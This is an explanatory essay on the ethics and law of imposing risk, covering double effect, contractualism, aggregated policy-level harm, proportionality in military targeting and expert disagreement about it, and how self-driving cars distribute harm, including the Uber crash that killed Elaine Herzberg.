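Lazar extends his view to doubts about whether the victim is innocent. Suppose Allie blows up a building to stop a sniper, but the man on the roof is actually Bruce, holding a camera. She wrongs him more seriously if she thought there was an 80% chance that he was innocent than if she thought there was a 1% chance. By the same reasoning, an officer whose strike hits a farmer would wrong him more seriously if the identification was weak than if the evidence was excellent and the officer was unlucky.

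For Lazar, the relevant probability is the one the agent sincerely and sanely believes. This is awkward for organisations, because it implies that a company that releases cars after testing them and finding a serious danger shows more disrespect than one that releases cars it sincerely believes are safe because it barely tested them. Lazar allows that failing to find out may be a separate wrong.

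Lazar also doubts that it matters how likely Allie was to kill Bruce in particular. Suppose any of ten people was equally likely to be the one inside. The chance that it was Bruce is then only 8%, but Lazar thinks Allie wrongs him just as much. This view is hard to reconcile with thresholds based on each person's own risk, and the disagreement matters when a policy spreads a danger across a large population.

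### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is right only if we could justify it to every person affected. On this view, small benefits to many people can't be added up to outweigh a large loss to one. But a person's objection to a risk seems very different before the outcome is known than it does afterward.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that we should look at objections beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the argument with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

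- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The chancy vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- The selective vaccine fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

Rüger assumes for illustration that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The table uses these values to show how much the worst-placed child loses compared with full health.

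| Vaccine | Largest expected loss beforehand | Largest loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | 2 | 2 |
| Chancy | 0.01 | 10 |
| Selective | 10 | 10 |

We should choose the chancy vaccine if we compare objections beforehand, but the paralysing one if we compare them afterwards. With the chancy vaccine, about 1,000 children will die from the virus, and each of them will lose far more than a leg.

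Frick argues for judging beforehand mainly by considering one child at a time. If Ann were the only patient, her doctor would choose the chancy vaccine, because its expected value for her is 9.99, compared with 8 for the paralysing vaccine. The same is true of every other child. If we choose the chancy vaccine for all of them, we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child, given what we knew. We couldn't say this if we had paralysed a million children to avoid those deaths.

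Rüger rejects this argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. If the villain shoots at the weakest box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, flying glass will permanently disfigure the people inside, reducing each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. We have to choose between these outcomes. If we can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, a contractualist will save her, because her objection is much stronger than anyone else's.

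Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weakest one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there, so letting the villain shoot at that box has an expected value of about 9.62 for each hostage, versus about 9.52 for the alternative. On Frick's view, we should let the villain kill whoever is inside. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

This is a serious objection, though each hostage could reasonably ask us to do what Frick recommends. A more practical worry is that Frick's view might reward people for not finding out who is in danger. Frick partly addresses this with an example in which a test to identify the doomed children would be very expensive. He says we can justify the vaccine to each child given "justifiable limits" on what we can be expected to spend to find out more. A company couldn't use that defence if a cheap test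 would have revealed which pedestrians its cars fail to detect.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's objections only for objective risk, not for our ignorance. If Zeta is already in the weakest box, her death is not a matter of chance, even if we can't see her. But Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist in the physical world, and he thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it needs them.

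Judging risks by their outcomes is also a problem, because almost any useful activity will eventually kill someone. In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), Barbara Fried argues that refusing to weigh small benefits to many people against a serious risk to one would rule out all action if applied to ordinary conduct. Scanlon originally judged risks by their outcomes, but according to Rüger he has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

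Even if Frick is right about which risks we may take, the families of the children who died may have a claim to compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging risks beforehand cannot explain why victims of risky but useful practices should be compensated. This is a good reason to keep permissibility separate from liability. The justification we gave Ann's parents before the injection explains why we chose the vaccine, but not who should bear the cost if she dies.

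### When the risk is the means

In a risky rescue, such as dangerous surgery, the risk is the chosen means. Rescues also differ from the doctrine's usual examples because their good and bad effects cannot both happen. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke calls these incompatible outcomes. A tactical bomber who succeeds destroys the factory and also kills the people nearby, but when a parent throws a child from a burning building, the child either survives or dies. The parent does not accept the child's death as a consequence of success, because the rescue fails if the child dies.

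The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the doctrine of double effect can't explain why risky rescues are permissible, since they count as what Quinn calls harmful direct agency. A surgeon, for example, deliberately involves the patient in a dangerous operation, and if it goes wrong, the operation kills the patient. The better explanation is that the risk is taken for the patient's own benefit, usually with the patient's consent.

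That explanation doesn't apply when someone exposes one group of people to a risk in order to help another. Suppose a company sends unfinished cars into a crowded street to learn how they cope with pedestrians. It doesn't want to hit anyone, and a collision is no use to it if it could learn as much from a near miss. But it is using the pedestrians, because it can't run the test without them. If a car hits one, this seems to be direct agency under Quinn's definition. An ordinary taxi ride is different because it doesn't need pedestrians. The test may still be justified, particularly if the risk is small and the results save lives, but the company would need a stronger justification than if the pedestrians had merely been in the way.

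### How small risks become policy-level harm

A risk that is negligible on one journey can become a near certainty over many. If a fleet of driverless cars causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, we should expect 10 deaths over 2 billion miles.

To find the chance that nobody dies, let *p* be the chance of a death on any one mile and *n* the number of miles. If the risk is the same on every mile and the miles are independent,

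chance of no deaths = (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

Here *p* is 0.000000005 and *n* is 2 billion, so *np* is 10. The chance of no deaths is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The table shows how quickly the chance of at least one death rises.

| Distance driven | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 0.00000005 | 1 in 20 million |
| 100 million miles | 0.5 | 39% |
| 600 million miles | 3 | 95% |
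| 2 billion miles | 10 | 99.995% |

This is policy-level harm, which is unlikely in any one decision but nearly certain over all the decisions a system makes.

The same calculation applies to military targets. Suppose, as an illustration, that a program proposes 1,000 targets, each with an independent 2% chance of being misidentified, and that commanders attack them all. Every strike would pass a 5% threshold for misidentification, but the commanders should expect to attack 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 wrong targets. The chance that they attack no wrong targets is 0.98^1,000, or about 2 in a billion.

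But software doesn't always fail independently, because cars running the same program can all make the same mistake. Suppose a fleet is perfectly safe unless a faulty update gets through, and there is a 10% chance of an update that kills 100 people before engineers can withdraw it. The expected number of deaths is still 10, but there is a 90% chance that nobody will die. A regulator comparing the two fleets faces the same choice as the commander with his two bombs, but with larger numbers.

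### Does anyone foresee each death?

When the company releases the first fleet, it is almost certain that its cars will kill someone, but it doesn't know who, when or where. Rüger reports that Frick distinguishes between knowing that someone will die and knowing of a particular person that they will die. The company has only the first kind of knowledge, like the doctors who choose the chancy vaccine.

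Under the doctrine of double effect, a company that knows its fleet of cars will kill some people foresees those deaths as a side effect of releasing the fleet. It doesn't need to know who will die, just as a tactical bomber can foresee the deaths of people near a factory without knowing their names. But the deaths are not foreseen side effects of particular journeys. Sending a car on a ten-mile trip with a 1 in 20 million chance of killing someone imposes a risk. If the car does kill a cyclist, the company foresaw that there would be deaths like this one, but not that this trip would cause one.

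Whether a death was foreseen therefore depends on which decision we mean. The directors who released the fleet have to justify about ten deaths, while the technician who sent out one car has to justify a tiny risk, and perhaps nothing more if she had no reason to think anything was wrong with the car.

In military targeting, an officer who orders a strike on a misidentified farmer aims at the farmer, so the farmer's death is not a side effect of the strike. But the headquarters that adopted the targeting program doesn't aim at any farmers. It expects about 20 mistaken strikes and would prefer none, so for headquarters these are foreseen side effects of using the program.

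Near certainty itself shouldn't be given too much weight, because it depends on how much driving we count together. Suppose ten companies each drive a tenth of the 2 billion miles. Each company then expects one death and has a 37% chance of causing none. No company is nearly certain to kill anyone, but the regulator who licenses all ten can be nearly certain that someone will die. Dividing the fleet doesn't save any lives or change the ratio of deaths to miles. If each mile brings the same benefit, the ratio of harm to benefit also stays the same.

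Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* raises a similar puzzle. In a single choice, it seems right to spare enough people a headache rather than avert a small enough risk of one death. If we make that choice often enough, some people will almost certainly die as a result, yet it still seems permissible to keep making it. The doctrine of double effect can permit this policy even when deaths are nearly certain, because foreseen deaths can be justified. But that near certainty means that whoever chooses the policy can't justify it by considering each choice only on its own.

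### Virtual certainty and recklessness

Criminal courts also have to decide how certain a harm must be before foreseeing it counts as worse than taking a risk. The leading English case is *R v Woollin*, which the House of Lords decided in 1998. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died. Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer this intention if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury.

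The House of Lords held that this standard was too low and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. If death or serious injury was not the defendant's purpose, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain to result from what he did, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised this.

Recklessness requires much less than intention. In English law, a person is generally reckless about a result if he realises there is a risk of it and unreasonably takes that risk. Allie's 80% chance of killing someone is probably not a virtual certainty, so a jury could not find on that basis that she intended to kill, but it could easily find that she was reckless.

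The judges in *Woollin* were considering a single act of violence, and their test leaves unclear how to treat a risk combined across many separate acts. A fleet with a 99.995% chance of causing a death might seem to meet the test on the figures alone, but that chance is the combined risk of 200 million ten-mile journeys, each extremely unlikely to hurt anyone. Not knowing who would die would not help the directors, since someone who throws a grenade into a crowd doesn't know that either. The difference is that one throw of the grenade is virtually certain to kill. If combining the risks of lawful journeys were enough, the managers of any large bus company could count as intending to kill, however safely they ran it.

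Recklessness is a better fit because a court has to ask whether taking the risk was reasonable, and the answer can depend on how useful the cars are and what the company did to make them safer. The court would still have to choose which decision to examine. The *Model Penal Code* requires a substantial risk for recklessness, and a 1 in 20 million chance of a death is hardly substantial, but ten expected deaths certainly are. If the directors knew that a cheap repair would have prevented five of those deaths and released the cars without it, a prosecutor should be able to rely on the figure for the whole fleet.

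## What does proportionality require, and can people or machines judge it?

A court that decides whether a risk was reasonable has to weigh the expected harm against the reason for taking the risk. The fourth condition of the doctrine of double effect requires a similar judgment. As Gould points out in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, a raid like the tactical bomber's meets the first three conditions, so whether it is permissible depends entirely on whether the civilian deaths are proportionate to the good it would do.

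The laws of war contain a rule of the same name. An attack can comply with that rule and still fail the moral condition.

### The legal rule

Article 51(5)(b) of *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", injury to civilians or damage to their property "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, includes the same prohibition. This customary rule, Rule 14 in the collection by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

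Convicting a person of a crime takes more than showing that they broke the proportionality rule. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the accused must have launched the attack knowing that it would cause harm "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". Lawyers usually read "overall" as letting the defence count benefits to a wider operation, although *Excessive Collateral Civilian Casualties and Military Necessity* remarks that "concrete and direct overall" may look like an oxymoron. The statute lists this crime only for international conflicts, so a commander in a civil war can break the customary rule without committing it.

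The words "expected" and "anticipated" tie the rule to what the attacker could know beforehand. Suppose the commander's staff carefully estimate that bombing the rocket store will kill four residents, but thirty die because somebody had filled the basement with gas canisters. The attack may still have been lawful. If the staff had expected thirty deaths for a trivial gain, the attack would have been unlawful even if everyone happened to be out and nobody was hurt. Broude and Levy (2019) point out in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that the law requires later investigators to consider only the information available at the time of the decision.

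### Lawful attacks that may be wrong

An invading army can gain a military advantage just as a defending army can, so if the rockets belong to a country resisting an invasion, the invader's commander may lawfully weigh the benefit of destroying them against the lives of the people next door. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that only goods that belong to a war's just aims count morally. On his view, ending a recession does nothing to justify a war, although an economic collapse caused by the war would count against it. An invader with no just aim would therefore have no good that could justify even one civilian death.

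In *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, Trumbull (2023) argues that even a defender may not knowingly kill innocent civilians. People keep their right to life unless they do something morally relevant to forfeit it, he says, and an attacker's good intentions do not remove that right. Yet he would keep the legal rule that permits some incidental killing, because soldiers can't tell which civilians share responsibility for a war, and because a total ban would tempt states to widen the class of people they may attack directly.

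That is a good reason for the law to be more permissive than morality. Trumbull's moral position is harder to accept, because it would forbid a commander to destroy rockets about to kill hundreds of people if the strike would also kill one child living next door. Defenders of double effect can agree that the child has a right to life and still hold that a grave enough reason may override that right.

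### Necessity and precautions

Here, an attack is necessary if no less harmful attack would achieve the same advantage. Necessity and proportionality are separate requirements. If a small bomb would destroy the rocket store and kill one resident, using a large one that kills four is wrong, even if four deaths would not have been excessive. If every way of destroying the store would kill forty residents, the attack is necessary but may still be disproportionate.

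Much of what necessity requires in practice comes from the duty to take precautions. Rule 15 in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to them. Rule 20 covers the duty to warn civilians, and Rule 24 the duty to move them away from military targets. The protocol also requires attackers to verify their targets, to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, and to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage.

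The duty to take precautions covers only feasible ones, but the ban on excessive harm has no such limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2020) calls the ban absolute. A commander under fire may have no time for a second reconnaissance flight, but that does not entitle him to cause excessive deaths.

*Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) adds that what counts as reasonably available information depends on an army's resources and time. Software could therefore make the duty stricter, because an army that can estimate within seconds how many people are in a building can hardly claim that it lacked time to find out.

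According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium*, the rule covers only incidental harm from an attack on a military objective, and it compares that harm with the advantage expected from the specific attack. It therefore doesn't cover the farmer whom an officer mistakes for a fighter. That case falls under the duty to verify and the protocol's presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

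Weighing each attack separately leaves out the total harm a targeting policy causes. A headquarters could approve a thousand strikes, each proportionate on its own, without comparing the total deaths with what the campaign achieved. The moral condition of proportionality also applies to the total harm, because whoever adopts a targeting program has to justify it.

### Comparing lives with military advantage

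Nobody has found a common unit for weighing civilian deaths against destroyed rockets. *Excessive Collateral Civilian Casualties and Military Necessity* calls them "incommensurable values", and even specialists describe the limit on civilian harm in different terms. In 2007, during a course for US Army lawyers preparing to go to Iraq, Wright asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" means. The answers from an Israeli military planner, an ICRC legal adviser and an American commentator ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was merely unreasonable.

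One response is to convert the advantage into lives. The Israeli legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer recommends this wherever possible, in a comment published with the report by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*. If destroying the rockets would probably save eight people in the commander's own country, the commander can compare eight lives with four. Kremnitzer would also tighten the rule to require that the advantage significantly outweigh the harm.

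He offers another test for cases where the conversion is difficult. The commander should imagine the enemy making a similar attack for a similar advantage, and ask how many deaths among his own country's civilians he would accept as justified. This is a useful check on partiality, but two sincere officers could still reach different numbers. A government that cared little about its own citizens could also pass the test while killing many foreigners.

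### How far do experts agree?

Statman and colleagues studied whether people who understand the rule can apply it reliably. They recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American civilians in neither group. The full study also appeared in English as De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), *Unreliable Protection*.

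All the participants read about a country defending itself against an unjustified invasion. In one scenario, it had a brief opportunity to attack the enemy's military headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value. In a second, it could attack a fairly small air base of tactical value, one of three the enemy had. Both targets stood near crowded residential areas. Because people often confuse necessity with proportionality, the researchers stipulated that a less deadly attack would not gain the same advantage.

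Participants who considered the target legitimate could permit an attack only if it killed no civilians, permit it at almost any cost in lives, name the highest number of deaths they would allow, or say that they couldn't give a reasoned answer. The researchers then assessed reliability by three criteria:

- Agreement: whether members of a group gave similar answers about the same target.
- Sensitivity: whether they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target.
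- Resistance to bias: whether they ignored irrelevant details, such as the order of the scenarios, whether the attack lay in the past or the future, and whether the description mentioned a figure of 30 deaths.

The academics and officers avoided the two extreme answers more often than the civilians did, which suggests that they understood the principle. They also passed the sensitivity test, which the civilians failed. But no group came close to agreeing on a number. The table covers only the participants who named a number. Its last column shows the width of the middle half of the answers divided by the median.

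| Target and group | Number of answers | Median limit on deaths | Middle half of answers | Spread ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: academics | 66 | 125 | 50–500 | 3.6 |
| Headquarters: officers | 99 | 50 | 30–200 | 3.4 |
| Headquarters: civilians | 196 | 47.5 | 10–100 | 1.9 |
| Air base: academics | 69 | 50 | 15–100 | 1.7 |
| Air base: officers | 99 | 50 | 20–100 | 1.6 |
| Air base: civilians | 160 | 40 | 12–100 | 2.2 |

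At least a quarter of these academics would have allowed no more than 50 deaths in an attack on the headquarters, and at least a quarter would have allowed 500 or more, so the two groups would have disagreed about an attack expected to kill 200 people. A few very large answers raised the civilians' average limit for the headquarters to 53,393.

The officers' median was the same for both targets, but they still passed the sensitivity test because it compared each person's two answers. On average, officers who named figures for both targets allowed more deaths at the headquarters.

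Statman and colleagues treated a spread no larger than the median as reasonable agreement. No group met that standard when the experts were split by nationality. The non-American academics judging the headquarters came closest, with a spread 1.15 times the median, and the American officers judging the same target were furthest from it, at 5.43 times. The American experts set higher limits than the others and disagreed more among themselves. Officers with combat experience did not answer very differently from officers without it.

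The results on bias are less persuasive. Statman and colleagues concluded that only the officers resisted bias, but none of the three irrelevant details had a statistically significant effect on any group at the 5% level, so this is weak evidence that officers are less biased than academics.

The finding about disagreement is much stronger, but it has two limitations. For each target, fewer than half the people in each sample named a number, so the medians may not represent the whole sample. And as Kremnitzer notes, participants may have disagreed about how much the attack would achieve as well as about how many lives that was worth. They knew that destroying the headquarters would have considerable value, but had to imagine how much.

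### Judging the process or the person

Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan don't conclude that armies should abandon the principle. Experts can still recognise extreme cases, where an attack kills very few people for a great advantage or a great many for a small one. The drafters of the protocol may have chosen "excessive" with only the worst cases in mind. For cases in between, the two researchers suggest that a state might hold back when in doubt, unless it is fighting for its existence. They admit that holding back can also lead to deaths, because it may leave civilians exposed to enemy attacks.

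Amichai Cohen, a specialist in international law who also commented on the report, thinks that looking for a number misses the rule's purpose. He would judge the commander by five duties: to gather intelligence about civilians nearby, to minimise harm to them when planning, to warn them unless that would defeat the operation, to leave the decision to whoever knows most about its effects on them, and to investigate afterwards if civilians are hurt. According to Cohen, the few defendants whom international courts have convicted of breaking the proportionality rule had also failed to take every precaution, so none was convicted for excessive harm alone.

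An investigator can check most of these duties from records, which is an advantage when software did part of the work. But a commander could carry out all five and still act disproportionately, for example by killing two hundred people to destroy one broken launcher. Cohen's proposal is better as a way of enforcing the rule than as an account of what it means.

A sequel, *In Bello Proportionality (2022)*, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give soldiers practical guidance. It suggests turning to virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than from rules or totals. We might then ask whether a just and compassionate commander who knew what was at stake could have ordered the strike. This approach fits Mangan's description of the four conditions as a guide to prudent judgment. It also makes the task harder to hand to a machine, because a program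 that imitates a good commander's past decisions has no character that would give us reason to trust its decision in a new case. Good commanders may also disagree with one another as much as the officers in the study did.

### Who counts as a civilian?

Anyone weighing civilian deaths must first decide which of the people nearby are civilians. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five studies, with 2,204 participants in all, on how people treat bystanders they know nothing about. In the first, 464 Americans read about a pilot who could fire a missile at a farmhouse in Iraq. The missile would kill an Islamic State chemical weapons maker and one other person. The researchers varied what they told participants about the second person.

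When the bystander was another Islamic State soldier, 77.9% of participants said the pilot should fire, compared with 24.2% when he was an innocent farmer. When participants knew nothing about him, 58.5% said the pilot should fire, far more than the 31.8% who said so when he was a farmer profiting from the war. They also rated the unknown person as more deserving of death than any bystander they knew wasn't a soldier, including one who supported the group's extremism.

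A rough calculation shows how strong an assumption this would take. If people's willingness to fire rises in step with the probability *p* that the bystander is a soldier, then

77.9*p* + 24.2(1 − *p*) = 58.5

which gives a *p* of about 0.64. Participants responded as though an unknown person in a farmhouse was more likely than not to be an enemy soldier, although nothing in the story said so. The presence of a weapons maker is some evidence about the company in the house, so the assumption wasn't baseless. But the protocol requires the opposite presumption.

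A second version gave similar results in 2020, when the conflict was less prominent in the news. The pattern also appeared in a fictional war. British participants were less willing to bomb than Americans, which Danielson and colleagues attribute to weaker support for "total war", the idea that enemy civilians are legitimate targets. The participants were members of the public, so the studies don't show that trained officers make the same assumption.

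### Three judgments in one

A judgment of proportionality combines an estimate of how many civilians will die, an estimate of the military advantage, and an exchange rate between them. In simplified form, an attack is proportionate if

expected civilian deaths ≤ *k* × expected advantage

where *k* is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this number a coefficient, and told the Israel Democracy Institute, in *Study Reveals*, that the researchers had hoped experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't".

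To use invented numbers for the rocket store, it holds 40 rockets, one in ten would get through the country's defences, and each of those would kill two people on average. Destroying the store would then save 40 × 0.1 × 2 = 8 lives. If *k* is 1, so that saving one life can justify one death, the commander may accept up to eight deaths, and the strike that kills four is proportionate. If the enemy could replace three-quarters of the rockets before using them, the strike would save only two lives, and four deaths would be too many. Four would also be too many if *k* were 0.25, because even saving all eight lives would then justify only two deaths. Two officers could disagree about this strike because they have different views of enemy logistics or different moral views, and no one could tell which from their verdicts alone.

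Software is best suited to the first estimate. It can combine the layout of a building, the size of a bomb and the usual movements of residents, and investigators can later compare its predictions with the number of people who died. The estimate still depends on who counts as a civilian. Suppose ten unidentified people are near the target. A program that assigned each a 64% chance of being a fighter would predict 3.6 civilian deaths if all ten died, while one that followed the protocol's presumption would predict ten. The first program would approve many more strikes, even if both accepted the same number of civilian deaths for a given military advantage.

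The military advantage is harder to compute. An army can estimate how many rockets a store holds, but it can't observe how the war would have gone if it had left the store alone, so it has little to check the program's predictions against. The problem is worse for a headquarters, because destroying it might shorten the war or bring more ruthless officers to power. Statman and colleagues told participants that nobody could predict with certainty how the attack would affect the outcome of the war or the number of lives lost. A program would face the same uncertainty, and its users could miss this if they saw only a single figure.

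The facts of a strike don't determine *k*. A program can work out which exchange rate a group of officers seems to use, then apply it consistently. But a program that learned its limit for the headquarters from the academics' median would allow 125 deaths, while one that learned it from the officers would allow 50. Someone has to choose which group, if either, the program should follow.

### What a fixed exchange rate implies

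In December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, called his army's estimated ratio of two Palestinian civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) takes this as confirming that Israel considered the ratio proportionate, given the difficulty of the fighting, but allows that Conricus may have meant the proportionality of the whole war rather than of particular attacks.

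A ratio of past deaths can't show that each attack was lawful, since it leaves out both what commanders expected and what they hoped to gain. If the ratio became a rule for future attacks, it would allow two civilian deaths to kill a general planning an offensive, and the same number to kill an army cook on the last day of the war. It would allow two thousand civilian deaths to kill a thousand low-ranking fighters, even if the enemy could replace those fighters within a month. On Kremnitzer's test, anyone who adopted the rule would also have to accept an enemy killing two of their own civilians for each soldier.

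An exchange rate based on advantage avoids the problem of the general and the cook, but it would still commit the people who set it to making the same trade whenever it is available. If they allow one civilian death for every life saved, and a program finds a thousand strikes that each kill four civilians to save five people, they have approved 4,000 deaths to save 5,000 lives. They might decide this is justified, but they would have to defend the total, including to the families of the 4,000.

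### Should armies write the number down?

The best argument for an explicit rate is that armies already use implicit ones. Among the officers who set a limit for the headquarters, the middle half ranged from 30 to 200 deaths, so the safety of people nearby would depend heavily on which officer was on duty. A written limit would treat residents of different streets alike. It would also let legislators, allies and lawyers object before an attack, when an objection could still save someone. Armies have set numerical casualty limits in actual campaigns, and choosing such a limit is a moral decision even if the number is kept secret.

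Publishing a program's limits could help an enemy, however. If an enemy knows that the program rejects any attack expected to kill more than 20 civilians, it knows how many people to keep beside a launcher. The protocol forbids using civilians as shields, but it doesn't release an army from its duties to civilians when the enemy violates the rules. An army could publish its method and show the figures only to independent inspectors, although the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

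Another danger is false precision. If a program estimates half the true number of deaths and three times the true advantage, the ratio of advantage to deaths will look six times better than it is. An officer who sees only "proportionate" next to a green light can't notice the error. The program should at least show the three judgments separately, with a range for each estimate, so that the officer can see whether the verdict depends on an optimistic guess about enemy supplies.

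Officers may also come to treat a limit as an allowance. If the program permits eight deaths and the planned strike would kill four, they might not look for a way to kill only one. That would breach the duty to take precautions, which applies even when the expected harm is far below the limit.

These objections are strongest against a program that approves attacks. A program that can only stop attacks, or refer them to a more senior officer, can rely on a much rougher exchange rate. It could use a strict limit to catch the extreme cases on which experts largely agree. A number below that limit would not authorize an attack, because an officer who wanted to go ahead would still have to give reasons and show that no safer option was available. The program would sometimes fail to stop an unjustified attack and sometimes block a justified one, which can also lead to deaths.

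## How do self-driving cars distribute foreseen harm?

A self-driving car that detects a shape in the road at 45 mph has only seconds to act, so its makers have to decide in advance how it will weigh the danger to different people. A targeting program, by contrast, can refer a doubtful strike to a senior officer.

### Why the trolley case fits badly

Philosophers have often approached these decisions through the trolley problem. In the usual version, a car that can no longer stop must either hit five pedestrians or swerve into one. Noah Goodall argued in 2016 that engineers should think about managing risk instead. In a real crash, the lone pedestrian might jump clear, or the car might skid and hit all six people.

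Kauppinen describes other differences between trolley cases and self-driving cars. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids pointed out that a person at a switch responds to one emergency as it happens, while programmers choose a general rule long before any emergency. The rule also applies to every car that runs the software, so a tiny risk on each trip can add up to policy-level harm. And the people on the trolley tracks are assumed to be innocent, whereas someone in a real crash may have caused it.

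Geoff Keeling replied in 2020 that trolley cases can be useful even if no car ever encounters one. Comparing simple cases helps us find out which features of a situation matter morally, and engineers can then look for those features in the decisions they make.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, accepts Keeling's reply but doubts that conclusions about human drivers carry over to self-driving cars. Suppose a man with a snake bite will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. Most people think he may not clear his road by pushing a boulder onto someone trapped below. But if the boulder is already rolling toward the person, he doesn't have to stop and block it with his car, because driving on would only allow harm, whereas pushing the boulder would do harm.

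Woollard argues that our bodies and belongings are really ours only if other people may not freely damage them and we don't have to let others use them whenever that would help. The strict rule against doing harm protects the person below the boulder, and the permission to allow harm protects the man with the snake bite.

People in front of a driverless car still need protection. Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. She thinks the car must stop, as a human driver would have to. Some philosophers think autonomous machines are more like natural disasters, which violate nobody's rights. But we already treat drivers as doing what their cars do, even when they freeze at the wheel, and Woollard thinks we could adopt a similar convention for driverless cars.

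The permission to allow harm is harder to transfer to driverless cars. In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist and kill him to save them. Keeling says it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard asks who would bear that demand if the car is empty. The car has no life of its own to protect, and its programmers have to write an instruction for the situation either way. If the law protected the owner, and the instruction didn't make the car dangerous in other situations, a regulator could reasonably require empty cars to prevent deaths that a human driver would be free to allow.

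Woollard deliberately leaves open whether the car may kill the motorcyclist. The collision itself would save the crowd, so it looks like direct agency on Quinn's definition, although the motorcyclist is also the source of the danger.

If a self-driving car carrying passengers blocks a runaway lorry, the passengers go with it without having to do anything. Their objection is therefore that someone else is endangering them, not that morality asks them to make a sacrifice. In Woollard's view, a permission to allow harm then becomes a constraint against doing harm.

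### Choices made before the emergency

Most of a car's influence over who gets hurt comes from ordinary settings such as speed. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph, but less than 6 metres from 20 mph. Driving slowly past a school makes the children safer but lengthens the passengers' trip.

Following distance also divides risk between people. A longer gap gives a car more room to stop but somewhat reduces traffic flow, and the car can't control how closely the vehicle behind follows. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported that another car hit a Waymo from behind while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company. Police cited the human driver for following too closely.

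Engineers must also decide how sure the car has to be that something is in its way before it brakes hard. Let *p* be the probability that the obstacle is real, *h* the harm of failing to brake for it, and *c* the harm of braking for nothing. If the car has to choose at once, braking is better when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, the car should brake when the probability that it would otherwise hit one is above about 0.1%. A company that waits until its software is 50% sure is treating the two outcomes as equally bad. In practice, a car can also slow down gently while it gathers more information.

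Needless stops hurt people. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes 11 injuries in 2025 among test drivers working on Waymo's cars, largely from aggressive braking. One driver missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no apparent reason.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the table gives the main steps.

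| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registered an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It again registered an unknown object, now partly in its lane, and planned to steer round it |
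| 1.2 | It predicted a bicycle in its path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Suppression ended, an alarm sounded, and the system began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but it discarded the record of her movement whenever it reclassified her. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane, when she was walking across the road. The NTSB also found that the design did not allow for jaywalking pedestrians.

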